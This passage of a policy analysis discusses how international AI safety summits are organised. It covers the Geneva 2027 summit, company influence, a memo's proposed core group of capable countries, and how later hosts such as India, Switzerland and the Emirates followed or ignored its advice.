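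The core has no comparable place for trade unions, campaigners or independent academics, who would contribute mainly through working groups, side events and the broad track. British critics complained of the same imbalance at Bletchley. A host could reduce the imbalance by inviting companies to sessions on how to test models and asking them to leave when governments negotiate what developers must do. It could also invite outside scientists to both kinds of session, since they can question a company's technical claims and have no product to protect.

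Companies will be in Geneva. The industry association digitalswitzerland calls itself an official partner of the summit and is planning a large side event (*Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*). Rösti told the association's members in September that businesses should write their own guidelines and standards for trustworthy AI.

The rule on sponsors deals with the crudest kind of influence, a company paying for a place on the agenda. But a government that wants to attract AI companies will listen to them whether or not they pay. The rule is also hard for outsiders to check. The budget is only 6 million francs, so two or three large sponsors could cover much of it. Publishing their names and contributions would make the government's promise more convincing.

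### Capable countries writing the criteria

A country that leads in AI will naturally think that capability is the right test for membership. Most of the people who wrote the memo work in countries that its criteria would admit, and none gives an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India. A forum could instead admit countries according to how much they depend on AI built abroad, or how badly an accident would hurt them. Kenya would do much better on either test, and Switzerland might too.

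A good reply to this is that the core exists to change how developers behave, and a government with no developers under its jurisdiction can promise very little. This justifies the jurisdiction criterion but gives less support to the other three, since a country can have excellent researchers and detailed laws without controlling any dangerous models. If members applied the jurisdiction criterion strictly, the core would shrink to the United States, China and perhaps a few others, and would probably exclude India.

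The proposed core would also favour one alliance in any vote. The EU and five of its members hold six of the sixteen places, and the United States and its other allies hold another six. China would have a seat, which is more than the institute network has offered it, but it could lose every vote on hosts and the agenda. It already has a UN forum where it can count on more support, and it has founded its own organization. It might also find joining a club of capable countries hard to reconcile with its claim to speak for the Global South.

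Taking turns by region would not solve the problem, because no African or Latin American country is on the list. Velasco and colleagues give Africa as an example of a region that might host, but no African country would be eligible to bid. They say membership would need periodic review as new countries emerge, but it is unclear how soon a review would admit any.

Andrey wants Geneva to do for AI what the Basel committee has done for banks. Central banks from a group of rich countries set up the committee in 1974, and governments around the world later adopted its rules, many without a say in them. China, India and Russia joined only in 2009, after a financial crisis had shown that the founders could not manage the risks alone. This history suggests that a small core group can be useful to outsiders, but that they may wait decades to join.

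### What later hosts adopted

France had planned its summit before the memo appeared, so India was the first host that could have used it from the start. India did nearly the opposite of what Velasco and colleagues recommended on who should take part and what the summit should cover. It set up no core group and opened the summit to hundreds of thousands of people. It also sought its declaration on the broad benefits of AI, while Velasco and colleagues had wanted to reserve political declarations for advanced systems.

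Governments have come closer to following the advice on timing and hosts, though possibly for other reasons. The summits were at first six months apart and now take place every twelve to sixteen months. No core group is known to have met separately between them. Hosts have so far alternated between Europe and Asia. At the Paris summit, Switzerland expressed interest in hosting, and it announced its intention in June 2025, two years ahead, but left the final decision to New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). There is no sign of competing bids or a vote. The United Arab Emirates learned in February 2026 that it would host in 2028.

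India, Switzerland and the Emirates also form an informal version of the troika. Parmelin promised continuity with New Delhi when he visited India again in October. But The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him saying that his government was still refining the summit's thematic focus, so the three hosts apparently had no shared multi-year plan. Geneva's planned handover of a declaration to the Emirates would be a step towards one.

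The advice to work with the UN has had some effect too. The Geneva summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, the yearly event of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, according to NDTV (2026), so delegates who might not travel twice can attend both. However, the UN's own Dialogue on AI governance, the other meeting where governments discuss rules, moves to New York in 2027.

Hosts have thus kept control over who is invited and what is discussed, which Velasco and colleagues most wanted them to share. The group foresaw the difficulty, writing in its memo that sustained political will would matter more than any particular design. A fixed core of participants would require the United States and China to agree on criteria, and the Trump administration objects to almost any new international body.

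Switzerland could still try the idea without a treaty or a vote, because it chooses the guests. It could hold one closed session on advanced AI and publish the conditions for joining several months beforehand. If the conditions included experience of testing models as well as control over developers, both China and Kenya would qualify. Britain published the list of participants for its own closed session in 2023 only afterwards.
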